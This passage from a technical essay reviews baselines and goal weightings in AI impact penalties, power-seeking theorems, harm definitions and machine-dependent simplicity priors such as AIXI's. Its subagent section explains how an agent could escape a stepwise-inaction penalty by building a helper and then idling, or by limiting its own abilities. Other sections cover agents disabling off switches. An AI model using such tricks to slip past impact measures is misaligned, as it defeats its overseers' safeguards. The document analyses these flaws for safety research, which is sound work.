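where N_i is the number of steps to the goal. The larger of the two numbers is never less than N_i(s′), so no policy can earn more than the baseline policy does, and the interference incentive disappears. In such worlds, the incentives are the same as those of relative reachability with inaction from the start, which also means that the agent may offset its own useful work.

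The table gives the average number of interference behaviors or side effects per episode for agents that computed the auxiliary reward exactly. In this version of the Vase world, the vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. In the Box world, the agent has to push a box out of its way and should not push it into a corner. In the last world, two boxes stand between the agent and some coins.

| Auxiliary reward | Interference in Sushi | Side effects in Vase | Side effects in Box | Side effects with two boxes |
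|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the baseline removed interference and changed nothing else. When a small neural network replaced the exact calculation, the baseline cut interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. It again left side effects unchanged, though they were no longer zero. With three boxes, where the exact method ran out of memory, the agent using the network caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three when there was no auxiliary reward.

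The proof does not cover worlds with chance in them. Suppose a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone when they would knock it over, and keep the vase intact in the other 90% of cases. It therefore has to compare the outcome with what would have happened this time, rather than with an average over both cases. A simulator can rerun the world with the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

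### What counts as doing nothing

In a grid world, doing nothing is one of the listed actions, but in other settings it is often unclear what doing nothing would mean. If it means letting go of the wheel for a driver on a winding road, the default outcome at every moment is a crash. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* points out that such a driver would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would spill it anyway. With rollouts, the driver may also be penalized for every turn of the wheel, because each turn prevents a crash that happens in the baseline.

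Inaction from the start avoids this if the car is still in the garage when the episode begins. But as Lindner and colleagues note, an AI may take over from a human driver at full speed, and then doing nothing from the start also leads to a crash. If the baseline is instead a world where no driver ever left home, the roads are empty, and every car in ordinary traffic counts as having an impact on all the others because it slows them down.

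Using expected behavior as the baseline gives intuitive results. People expect drivers to stay in their lane, so normal driving has almost no impact and falling asleep at the wheel has a lot. But someone has to find out what people expect, their expectations may conflict, and an agent with an unusual task may have no expected behavior. Turner suggested training a deliberately less capable policy and using it as the baseline instead of inaction. That baseline would be much like a learned reference policy in a KL penalty and would have the same problems.

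"Never turned on" is ambiguous too. Armstrong and Levinstein observe that if the signal to turn on the AI failed to get through, the engineers would probably try again, so the baseline world would contain the same AI, started a little later. To exclude this, designers have to specify a world in which the AI fails to start and people don't react as they normally would. This makes it less clear that the baseline world is what would happen by default.

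Lindner and colleagues argue that small differences also grow in a chaotic environment, so even an ordinary movement leads to a state very different from the baseline. If the penalty weight β is high, an agent that can predict these differences will do nothing, and if β is low, the penalty may fail to stop real damage. Armstrong and Levinstein's use of probabilities helps only while the agent cannot foresee the consequences, so a more capable agent faces a larger penalty for the same movement.

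### Escaping the baseline through a subagent

*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes a way Stuart Armstrong found for an agent to get around stepwise inaction. The penalty compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing, so it is zero whenever the agent does nothing. An agent can build a second agent that pursues the same goal, then do nothing forever. In a deterministic world, the first agent's penalty is zero from then on, whatever the second agent does.

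The agent still has to avoid a penalty while it builds the subagent. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong describes a robot whose goal is to reach a blue button, with a penalty for any change in how quickly it could reach a red one. The robot builds a helper next to itself and programs it to wait two turns and then act without restriction. Throughout, the robot could still reach the red button as quickly as before, so it incurs no penalty.

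One commenter replied that rollouts exist to catch such delayed effects and that designers could choose auxiliary rewards to expose the helper, for example by rewarding any state other than the one before the helper was created. The helper's activity would then show up in the rollout, and the robot would be penalized for building it. Armstrong answered that the robot does not need a penalty of zero, because designers set β low enough for it to do something useful, and building a helper might incur a smaller penalty than any other useful plan.

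Armstrong also argued that rollouts turn the stepwise inaction baseline into one of inaction from the moment of construction. The commenter agreed and said this could benefit the agent, because a helper driving a car would no longer be penalized for each turn of the wheel.

With inaction from the start as the baseline, whether an agent can avoid the penalty by building a helper depends on the deviation measure. Armstrong and Levinstein's variables describe the world, so the penalty is the same whether the agent or its helper changes them. Relative reachability penalizes only losses in the agent's own ability to reach other states, and the agent still has to preserve that ability if it builds a helper. Penalties on gains in ability are much weaker, because a helper that takes no orders adds nothing to what the agent itself can do. Naiff and Goel reach the same conclusions in their review.

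The agent may not even need a helper to lower its penalty. In Armstrong's grid world, a robot that could make itself unable to turn while walking could pass close to the red button without gaining the ability to press it. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in the future, and the agent can change that by limiting its own abilities.

These examples are hand-built, and nobody trained an agent to find the trick. But the zero penalty for staying still follows from the definition of stepwise inaction, so the only open question is how large a penalty the agent incurs during construction.

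### Default actions in definitions of harm

Formal definitions of harm need a baseline as well. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the expected harm of an action by comparing it with a default action:

h = E[max(0, U(outcome under the default) − U(actual outcome))]

U measures how good the outcome is for the person affected. The average compares each person's actual outcome with the outcome that person would have had under the default. A harm-averse agent maximizes the expected value of U − λh, where λ sets how much extra weight harm receives.

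In their main example, half of all patients with a disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive. Compared with no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because anyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have survived without treatment.

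The table extends the example to other defaults, on the assumption that Treatment 2 kills patients regardless of how they would have fared otherwise.

| Action | Harmed, if the default is no treatment | Harmed, if the default is Treatment 1 | Harmed, if the default is Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 16% | 0% |

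Richens and colleagues prove that, for any default and any positive λ, an agent maximizing U − λh never chooses an action if another is at least as good for the person on average and less harmful. But the agent's choice still depends on the default. The two treatments have equal expected utility, so the agent picks the less harmful one, which is Treatment 1 if the default is no treatment and Treatment 2 if the default is Treatment 2.

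They also apply the method to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with a default dose of zero. A dose somewhat lower than the most effective one reduces harm by 90% and benefit by only 2%. If the default were the most effective dose, lowering it would count as harming every patient who would have done better on the full amount.

Whether withholding something is harmful depends on the default. Suppose Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs that would be worth 1 to him. If the default is that Alice keeps the clubs, the harm is 0. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the natural default is that she hands them over, and the harm is 1. Similarly, a doctor who fails to give a patient the standard treatment causes harm, while a passing stranger who also does not treat the patient causes none. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default. They see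 the freedom to choose it as an advantage, since whether a treatment is effective, for example, also depends on what it is compared with.

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern use a default level of utility instead of a default action in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). An outcome can count as harm only if it leaves the person below that level. In their version of the example, Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs but keeps them. Robin had no reason to expect clubs, so the default is to have none, and Batman does no harm. But if Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and received a new set at the start of every season, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern find it plausible that the default includes the clubs. Here the default comes from what people have learned to expect. They accept that in harder cases, such as euthanasia, reasonable people can disagree about the default and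 therefore about whether anyone was harmed.

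## Choosing the goals over which impact and power are averaged

A baseline defines what to compare an agent's effects with, but not how much each effect counts. Relative reachability gives every lost state equal weight. Other measures are based on goals instead of states, and evaluate how an action changes what the agent could achieve if it had a different goal. The result depends on which goals the designers include and how they weight them, so the weighting over goals is a second reference distribution, in addition to the baseline.

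### Attainable utility preservation

In attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designers pick a set of auxiliary goals and penalize the agent for changing how well it could pursue them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the task reward R with

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − β · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

Q_i(s, a) is the reward the agent would collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, so the baseline is stepwise inaction. The absolute value makes gains in ability count as well as losses.

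Suppose a factory robot can take one of two shortcuts, one that spills paint on the floor and one that breaks a press. The table gives the attainable value of two kinds of auxiliary goal after each action.

| | Do nothing | Spill paint | Break the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cleaning goal | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Each manufacturing goal | 10 | 9 | 2 |

With three cleaning goals and one manufacturing goal, spilling paint changes the total by 19 out of 40, for a penalty of 0.475β, and breaking the press changes it by 8, for a penalty of 0.2β. With one cleaning goal and three manufacturing goals, the penalty is 0.225β for spilling paint and 0.6β for breaking the press. If the shortcuts save equal time, the robot breaks the press under the first set of goals and spills the paint under the second.

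The weights can determine which of two actions gets the larger penalty whenever each action changes some goal more than the other does. If one action changes every goal more, it gets the larger penalty under any weighting.

The units of reward also act as weights. Multiplying the rewards of the manufacturing goal in the first set by ten doesn't change the best way to pursue that goal, but it changes the penalties to 0.22β for the paint and 0.62β for the press. Dividing by the total cancels a change of units only if the same change applies to all the goals.

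Relative reachability is a special case of AUP, with one auxiliary goal for reaching each state and a penalty only for losses. Turner's first proposal included every goal that a program can compute, each weighted by 2^(−length of the program). This weighting is a simplicity prior, so it depends on the choice of universal machine.

### Experiments with random goals

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds with at most dozens of states. In four of them, the agent could complete its task with or without a side effect, such as pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. In the fifth, it could reach its goal only by disabling its off switch, so the best outcome was to leave the switch alone and not finish the task. They generated each auxiliary goal by giving every state a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. By default, they used 30 goals and drew new ones for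 each of 50 trials.

An agent that planned ahead with a perfect model of each world got the best outcome in all five. As with relative reachability, the agent disabled the off switch when the penalty counted only losses, because staying on never reduces what it can achieve. In the crate world, about five random goals were enough. Turner and colleagues argue that if attainable values for different goals were unrelated, finding a goal resembling "don't have side effects" would take an enormous number of draws. But the trials varied only which goals were drawn from a single distribution.

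The penalty weight β also affected whether the agent finished its task. The episode ends when the agent reaches its target, and it can then pursue no auxiliary goal, so finishing the task incurs the full penalty of β. The reward for finishing was 1, so the agent never finished when β was above 1.

Larger tests used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced the game and judged that AUP needed more research before anyone could use it in large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, took this up. SafeLife has billions of states, so learning to pursue a reward drawn separately for every state would take far too much experience. They used a single auxiliary goal instead:

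1. The agent moves at random for 100,000 steps and records what it sees.
2. A neural network called an encoder learns to compress each view into one number. That number is the auxiliary reward.
3. The agent spends a million steps learning how much of this reward it could collect from each situation.
4. It then trains on its real task for about four million steps, with the AUP penalty.

The agent earned reward for creating gray cells or removing red ones. The side-effect score measured how much it disturbed patterns of green cells, which did not affect the task reward. As a comparison, the researchers also tried a cruder auxiliary goal, a random weighted sum of the pixels in a low-resolution view. The table gives results relative to an agent with no penalty.

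| Task | Side effects, encoder goal | Task reward, encoder goal | Side effects, random pixel goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells, sparse board | 28% | Higher | Slightly reduced |
| Remove cells | About 75% | Similar | Not reduced |
| Create cells, fuller board | 63% | Lower | Slightly worse than with the encoder goal |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% | 52% |

(One sentence in the paper describes the result for the last entry as extremely poor, but the paper's figures and discussion contradict this.) The choice of goal made a large difference on some tasks. The encoder goal came from data about what varies in the agent's surroundings, so it was not random in the same sense as the grid-world goals.

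AUP was not always the best method. On two tasks where the green cells did not change by themselves, penalizing every difference from the starting state led to fewer side effects than AUP but also less reward. On the task with randomly appearing cells, that simpler penalty usually left the agent with no reward.

When Turner and colleagues varied the number of auxiliary goals on the first task, one worked well and more than two worked poorly, the reverse of what they had seen in the grid worlds, and they could not explain why. This result is probably weak evidence about broader sets of goals. By their description, the test kept the default encoder with a single output, so every extra goal was that same output, at most rescaled. Adding goals therefore gave the agent more values to estimate without making the goals more varied.

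### Why random goals might work, and doubts about it

Turner expects almost any set of goals to work for an advanced agent because most goals require the same things. An agent can achieve hardly any goal if it is switched off, and nearly all of them if it controls vast resources. A large change in the agent's power should therefore change how well it can achieve the goals in any reasonable set, even one with no connection to human values. On this view, AUP also barely penalizes changes that matter to no goal. If a patch of wall turns yellow and a random goal rewards blue pixels, the agent can look at something else, so its attainable value hardly changes. Relative reachability counts every state with an unpainted wall as lost.

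This argument is more convincing for shutdown than for the loss of particular options. Suppose an agent can move instantly to any of n states and stay there. If a goal gives each state an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1, the agent can expect n/(n+1) from the best one. Losing half of four states lowers this from 0.8 to 0.67. Losing half of a thousand states lowers it only from 0.999 to 0.998, because some other state is almost as good. If each goal instead rewards one particular state, losing half the states halves the average attainable value in both cases. In a large world, then, the attainable value averaged over random goals like those used in the grid worlds would drop noticeably after shutdown but might barely change if half the states were destroyed.

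Critics of the proposal raised two other doubts. The first is that the penalty, like relative reachability, depends on how the designers describe the states. If the description records the color of a vase, a random goal may reward green vases and not blue ones, so repainting a vase counts as impact. The second came from another critic, who expected that a penalty strict enough to block catastrophic plans would also block most useful ones, and that relaxing it to allow the useful plans would let catastrophic ones through.

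### Power as an average over goals

A weighting over goals can also measure how powerful a state makes an agent, without reference to any action. The definition in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* is

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_{R∼D}[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

D is the distribution over reward functions, and V*_R(s, γ) is the most reward the agent could collect under R starting from s, with later rewards discounted by γ per step. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

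Any state can be the most powerful under some choice of D. If D puts all its weight on a reward function that gives 1 for being shut down and 0 otherwise, shutdown has the highest possible power. The definition also assumes the agent always finds the best policy. By that standard, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some choice of ticket wins. An appendix therefore gives a version that uses the policies the agent would actually find.

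An action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's examples, one route keeps three final states open and another keeps only two of them. With uniform random rewards, the first route leads to a power of 3/4 and the second to 2/3. But the first route is a detour unless the state that only it can reach is the best one, so it is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

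### Relabeling the states

The paper's main theorems avoid choosing D because they compare different ways of assigning the same rewards to states. Suppose an agent can go left and be switched off for good, or go right and choose between two rooms. Any three different rewards, such as 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. Going left is best in the two where being off gets the 5, and going right is best in the other four.

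The general proof pairs up the reward assignments. Whenever going left is strictly better, swapping the rewards of "off" and the first room makes going right strictly better, so each assignment that favors left has its own partner that favors right, whatever the three numbers are. The same is true of distributions over reward functions. If a distribution makes going left more likely to be optimal, swapping the same two rewards throughout it gives a distribution that makes going right more likely to be optimal.

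The theorem requires the options on the right to contain a copy of those on the left, meaning that relabeling some states turns the left-hand options into some of the right-hand ones. Under this condition, at least as many relabelings favor right as favor left. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the share that favor right from at least a half to at least three quarters in a toy example. It also suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. The share grows with the number of copies, because being off is optimal only if it beats every other final state.

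This removes the dependence on any one D, but two other choices remain. The first is to count each relabeling equally, which *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* acknowledges in a footnote. If designers were five times as likely to choose each assignment that gives "off" the highest reward as each of the others, going left would be optimal 71% of the time. The paper accepts that designers try to choose good reward functions, but argues that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

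The second choice is the list of states. If the list distinguishes ten ways of being off, and the agent can choose among them, the left side contains copies of the right. One of the off states is then best in 10 of every 12 relabelings, and by the same theorem, most reward functions favor shutdown.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the theorem in terms of credences, or degrees of belief, about an agent's reward function. The restated theorem concerns how many relabeled sets of credences give one state more power than another. Someone predicting a real agent has only one set of credences and cannot tell from the theorem whether it belongs to the majority.

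### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow examines the instrumental convergence thesis by choosing a distribution over an agent's desires and working out what follows. The thesis holds that agents with very different goals will pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Gallow separates the claim that these means would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their ends, but few try to become one, because it takes a long time and they might fail. Thorstad draws the same distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

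Gallow's distribution assigns each possible world a number for how well it satisfies the agent, under three conditions:

- The expected number is the same for every world.
- Each number is as likely to fall above that average by a given amount as below it.
- The numbers for different worlds are independent.

For any two acts in a one-off decision, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is dancing. The difference between the acts' expected utilities is a sum over worlds, with each world's utility multiplied by how much more likely the first act makes that world than the second does. These multipliers sum to zero, so the average utility that all worlds share cancels, and what remains is as likely to be positive as negative.

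With more options or later decisions, Gallow does find three biases. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the agent leans toward acts that leave less to chance, because averaging over many outcomes makes an extreme expected utility less likely. It leans toward acts that allow more choices later. If it can take one of ten prizes, offered one per day, it takes the first only if that is its favorite, which has a probability of 1 in 10. It also leans toward keeping its current desires in many simple decisions. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals.)

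None of these biases favors survival or resources as such. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. The bias toward later choices favors roulette. The biases can also conflict, since an act that opens up more choices may leave more to chance. When asked about such a case, Gallow had no idea which bias would be stronger.

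Much of the disagreement with the power theorems comes from what counts as a separate world. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or change them in a way that makes it choose a. If it cares only about a and b, keeping its desires is never worse. But Gallow treats "a with old desires" and "a with new desires" as separate worlds, so the agent may also care how it reached a. If the values it places on the three possible results are independent draws from one distribution, keeping its desires is best two thirds of the time. The same arithmetic applies to gathering resources before choosing between a and b.

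Gallow notes that many formal treatments, including the power theorems, leave such information out of their worlds. But there is a range of cases between including it and leaving it out. If an agent values a almost equally however it comes about, its values for the two versions of a are strongly correlated, and the result moves from Gallow's toward the one in the theorems. One commenter objected to the independence condition because any realistic agent would value similar worlds similarly. Gallow replied that the distribution was the most natural one to be found, chosen out of charity to the thesis, and asked objectors which one they would use instead. That is a fair demand, but it applies equally to anyone who concludes from Gallow's distribution that real agents will not seek power.

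### Where a weighting can come from

Designers can base the weights in an impact penalty on their uncertainty about the reward function. *Conservative Agency* assumes that designers will find and correct mistakes in the reward function, and that the agent should still be able to pursue the corrected version. If the designers give each possible correction a probability and weight the losses by these probabilities, they get the expected loss from an action. Records of past corrections can help them set the probabilities. If three quarters of past changes to the factory robot's instructions concerned cleaning, the designers have a reason to prefer the first set of goals in the example above.

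Besides probabilities, the designers need a common scale for the losses. Records cover only the kinds of goals that have come up before, whereas the penalty is supposed to catch damage that nobody thought of. Turner and colleagues suggest training the agent to handle vases, clean, and make widgets, then using what it has learned as auxiliary goals for a more ambitious task. Adding some random goals to such a set would give at least a little weight to unforeseen damage.

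Feedback after deployment can partly make up for a poor choice of goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows any scoring functions in place of attainable values and adjusts β as results come in, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Someone still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable, and a guarantee on the long-run rate is of little use if a single failure would be catastrophic.

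The relevant distribution for predicting what trained agents will want is the distribution of goals that the actual training process produces. Researchers can in principle learn about this distribution by training many models, although they would have to infer each model's goals from its behavior.

Nothing comparable is available for claims about superintelligent agents in general, whose makers and training are unknown. Counting relabelings equally and treating all worlds alike are both ways of expressing ignorance, but they give different answers. The safest claims hold under every weighting, but even these depend on which goals are in the set. In the grid worlds, ending the episode reduced every auxiliary goal to zero, so no weighting could make it look harmless. This was true only because no auxiliary goal rewarded the agent for being off.

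## Choosing the programming language behind a simplicity prior

Turner's first proposal for weighting auxiliary goals and Cohen and colleagues' Bayesian imitator both use a simplicity prior, so both depend on the choice of a universal machine, or equivalently a programming language. This choice can determine everything an agent does. Researchers have often treated it as a technicality because a theorem limits its effect, but the limit is too loose to rule out such extreme cases.

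### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's prior

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. On a universal machine U,

K_U(s) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = s }

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. A million zeros have a low complexity in most languages, because a short loop prints them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, because hardly any such list has a program much shorter than the list itself.

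In 1964, Ray Solomonoff used program length to define a prior for predicting sequences. Imagine feeding the machine random bits, each from a fair coin toss. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

P_U(x) = Σ_p 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, except those that only add bits to a shorter program in the sum. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so short programs dominate the sum. The probability that the next bit is 1 is P_U(x1) divided by P_U(x). No algorithm can compute these values exactly, because no general method can tell whether a program still running will eventually print x.

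Suppose we have seen twenty zeros, and only two programs fit. One prints zeros forever, and the other prints twenty zeros followed by ones. If they take 10 and 14 bits, the odds are 16 to 1 that the next bit is a zero. In a language with a built-in command for "twenty zeros, then ones", the lengths could be reversed, and the odds would be 16 to 1 that the next bit is a one.

### The invariance theorem

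The invariance theorem states that changing the machine changes the complexity of every string by at most a constant. The proof uses a translator, a piece of code that makes one machine behave like another:

1. Let p be the shortest program that prints the string s on machine V.
2. Machine U is universal, so there is a translator t that makes U treat whatever follows as a program for V.
3. Running t followed by p on U therefore prints s, so K_U(s) ≤ K_V(s) + ℓ(t).
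4. A translator in the other direction gives the same bound with U and V exchanged.

The translators do not depend on s, so the same constant works for every string. The argument also applies to Solomonoff's prior. Each program for V has a counterpart on U that is ℓ(t) bits longer, so P_U(x) is at least 2^(−ℓ(t)) times P_V(x).

### How much the constant allows

Suppose the translator in each direction is 100 bits long. Switching machines can lengthen hypothesis A by up to 100 bits and shorten hypothesis B by up to 100 bits, which changes the odds between them by a factor of up to 2^200, or about 10^60. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives the same limit for the normalized weight of a single hypothesis. It also shows that a performance guarantee for a predictor trained on one machine's prior keeps its form under another machine's prior, but the constants may be large because they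 grow exponentially with the translator's length.

Undoing a factor of 2^200 takes 200 bits of evidence, meaning observations that are 2^200 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. This takes longer the more similar the hypotheses' predictions are. The table uses the example of a coin that is fair under one hypothesis.

| Translator length in each direction | Largest change in odds | Heads in a row needed, if the rival predicts only heads | Average tosses needed, if the rival correctly predicts 51% heads |
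|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 10^6 | 20 | 70,000 |
| 100 bits | 10^60 | 200 | 700,000 |
| 1,000 bits | 10^602 | 2,000 | 7 million |

One hundred bits is only about 12 characters of code, and an interpreter for one everyday programming language written in another is usually much longer. Some translators are far longer, as an example in Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows. It takes an ordinary universal machine and a string s of a million random bits, and defines a second universal machine that prints s if its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with 1, the second machine runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The probability of s is about 2^(−1,000,000) on the ordinary machine and more than 1/2 on the second. Imitating the ordinary machine on the second takes one extra bit, but imitating the second on the ordinary machine takes about a million bits, because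 the translator has to contain s.

### Why prediction can tolerate it

A common way to score a predictor is to add up −log₂ of the probability it gave to each bit that occurred, so its total loss on a sequence x is −log₂ P(x). By the inequality above, the total losses of two Solomonoff predictors differ by at most the length of the longer translator, no matter how long the sequence is. A difference of 100 bits over a million observations averages 0.0001 bits per observation.

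The same argument limits the loss relative to any computable predictor. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) proves this for weighted averages of predictors in general. On any sequence, the average loses at most −log₂ w bits more than a predictor with weight w. Under Solomonoff's prior, a predictor with a 50-bit program has a weight of at least 2^(−50), so the extra loss is at most 50 bits in total.

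This guarantee doesn't restrict when the extra loss occurs. Two machines with 100-bit translators can agree for a million observations and then assign the next observation probabilities that differ by a factor of about 2^100. It also matters whether we choose the machines before the data. As Sterkenburg points out, if we fix two machines and then consider longer and longer sequences, the difference in complexity per bit shrinks to zero. But the difference can be as large as we like if we fix the sequence first and then choose the machines.

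### AIXI and the dogmatic prior

An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it can hold a false belief about an untried action forever, whereas a predictor finds out what happened regardless of what it predicted. AIXI, an idealized agent defined by Marcus Hutter, shows how serious this problem can be. It considers every computable environment, meaning every program that receives actions and returns observations and rewards, and gives each a weight based on the program's length. It updates the weights as it observes the results of its actions, and chooses actions to maximize expected discounted reward.

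Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a "dogmatic prior" that can keep AIXI on almost any course. They scale rewards so that the value of a policy is between 0 and 1, and proceed as follows:

1. Choose any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, and a small number ε.
2. Define a trap environment. As long as the agent follows the policy, the trap produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as the ordinary prior. Once the agent departs from the policy, the reward is 0 forever.
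3. Give the trap a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the result is also a universal prior.
4. While the agent follows the policy, the trap and the ordinary prior make identical predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights.
5. Departing from the policy earns nothing in the trap and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore keeps following the policy as long as it expects to earn more than ε by doing so.

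When ε is 0.01, the agent stays 99% confident that any departure leads to zero reward forever, and it never tests this belief. It abandons the policy only if it expects less than about 1% of the maximum reward from following it. The construction exploits the same weakness as the switching programs that Cohen and colleagues described.

In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly might follow a policy that gets only every third bit right. Random guessing would do better, but the agent will not risk losing the third of the maximum reward it expects. In another, an agent choosing among slot machines can get stuck on any one that pays something on average. The threat fails if the agent cares only about its next reward, because it then has no future reward to lose. If the agent looks far enough ahead, the threat also does not apply to a class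 of simpler environments in which the agent can always recover from its mistakes.

A second construction makes AIXI indifferent to its actions. Suppose the agent makes m choices between 0 and 1, and rewards after that don't count. The rigged machine reads the first m bits of its program as a mask, and flips the agent's action at each step where the mask has a 1. Under the prior, the mask is random, so the environment receives random actions whatever the agent chooses. Every policy has the same expected reward, so AIXI's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties. For an agent that makes 1,000 choices, the rigged machine needs 1,000 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural, partly because it has to be designed for a particular lifetime.

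These constructions prove that no invariance theorem can limit the harm from a bad choice of machine for AIXI as it does for prediction. Proofs that hold for every universal machine therefore cannot guarantee that AIXI behaves sensibly, even in simple classes of environments. However, nobody would choose either machine by accident, and the constructions don't show that an ordinary language causes such failures.

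One remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends, as the agent BayesExp does. Its average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero on any machine, but it has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward. The criterion it satisfies is also weak, because an agent can meet it by entering a trap where rewards are low but the best remaining policy is easy to find. This remedy is unattractive to a safety researcher because the agent risks irreversible harm to avoid getting stuck in a bad policy.

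### Legg–Hutter intelligence

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence scores a policy by its average performance over all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ_ν w_ν · V_ν(π)

V_ν(π) is the expected discounted reward of policy π in environment ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and w_ν is the environment's weight under the simplicity prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if its own prior uses the same machine as the measure. Leike and Hutter show what happens if the machines differ:

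- If AIXI uses a suitable dogmatic prior, its score on an ordinary measure can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.
- If AIXI uses an ordinary prior, a rigged measure can give it a score close to 0. Suppose the measure puts 99.9% of its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.
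- For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some measure puts its score within any chosen margin of the maximum.

The ranking of two agents is just as flexible. If they ever act differently in the same situation, and later rewards still count, we can define an environment that leads to that situation and then rewards one agent's action and punishes the other's. Putting nearly all the weight on this environment ranks the favored agent higher, and swapping the reward and punishment reverses the ranking. Leike and Hutter use such environments to prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Pareto optimality had been one of the arguments that AIXI is optimal, but an agent that does nothing is Pareto optimal too.

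Some restrictions on the choice of machine are reasonable. For instance, requiring the prior to treat reward and punishment symmetrically gives an agent that acts at random a score of exactly 1/2. But this fixes only that agent's score, and many different machines meet the requirement.

### Attempts to find a natural machine

Müller's machine with the million-bit string seems obviously contrived, and he tried to formalize this impression. He proposed that unnatural machines are hard for other machines to imitate. Some input bits make a universal machine behave like another universal machine from then on, as when a first bit of 1 turns the contrived machine into the ordinary one. Müller defined a random walk that feeds in one random bit at a time and skips any bit that would stop the machine being universal. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, these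 shares (a stationary distribution) would be natural weights for the machines. Contrived machines would get little weight because other machines would rarely turn into them.

Müller proved that no such distribution exists by constructing an infinite series of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Machine M_i reads i bits and turns into the next machine in the series, unless all the bits are zeros, in which case it turns into an ordinary machine. The chance of continuing is 1/2 at M₁, 3/4 at M₂ and 7/8 at M₃. The product of all these chances is about 0.29, so the walk has at least that chance of following the series forever and never coming back. Müller compares the series to a computer virus, since each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

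He also gave a more general reason for the failure. Suppose we rename all output strings by a computable rule, such as flipping every bit. Renaming the outputs of every machine gives back the same set of machines, so a method that treats all machines alike must give a string and its renamed version the same probability. Repeated renaming can turn a string into infinitely many others. They would all need equal probability, but infinitely many equal probabilities add up to zero or infinity, never one.

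Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine in the set resets to one fixed machine whenever a certain string appears in the input. The resulting probabilities depend on the string and the fixed machine, and renaming the outputs gives another set that works equally well. He interprets renaming as a change in how we describe the world. For example, a record of the particles in a box of gas could list either positions or velocities first, and there is no physical reason to prefer one order.

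Müller concludes that no attempt can remove the dependence on the machine. His argument is convincing against methods that treat every computable encoding alike. Someone can still argue for a particular encoding, but the choice of machine then depends on that argument.

#### Short translators and minimal languages

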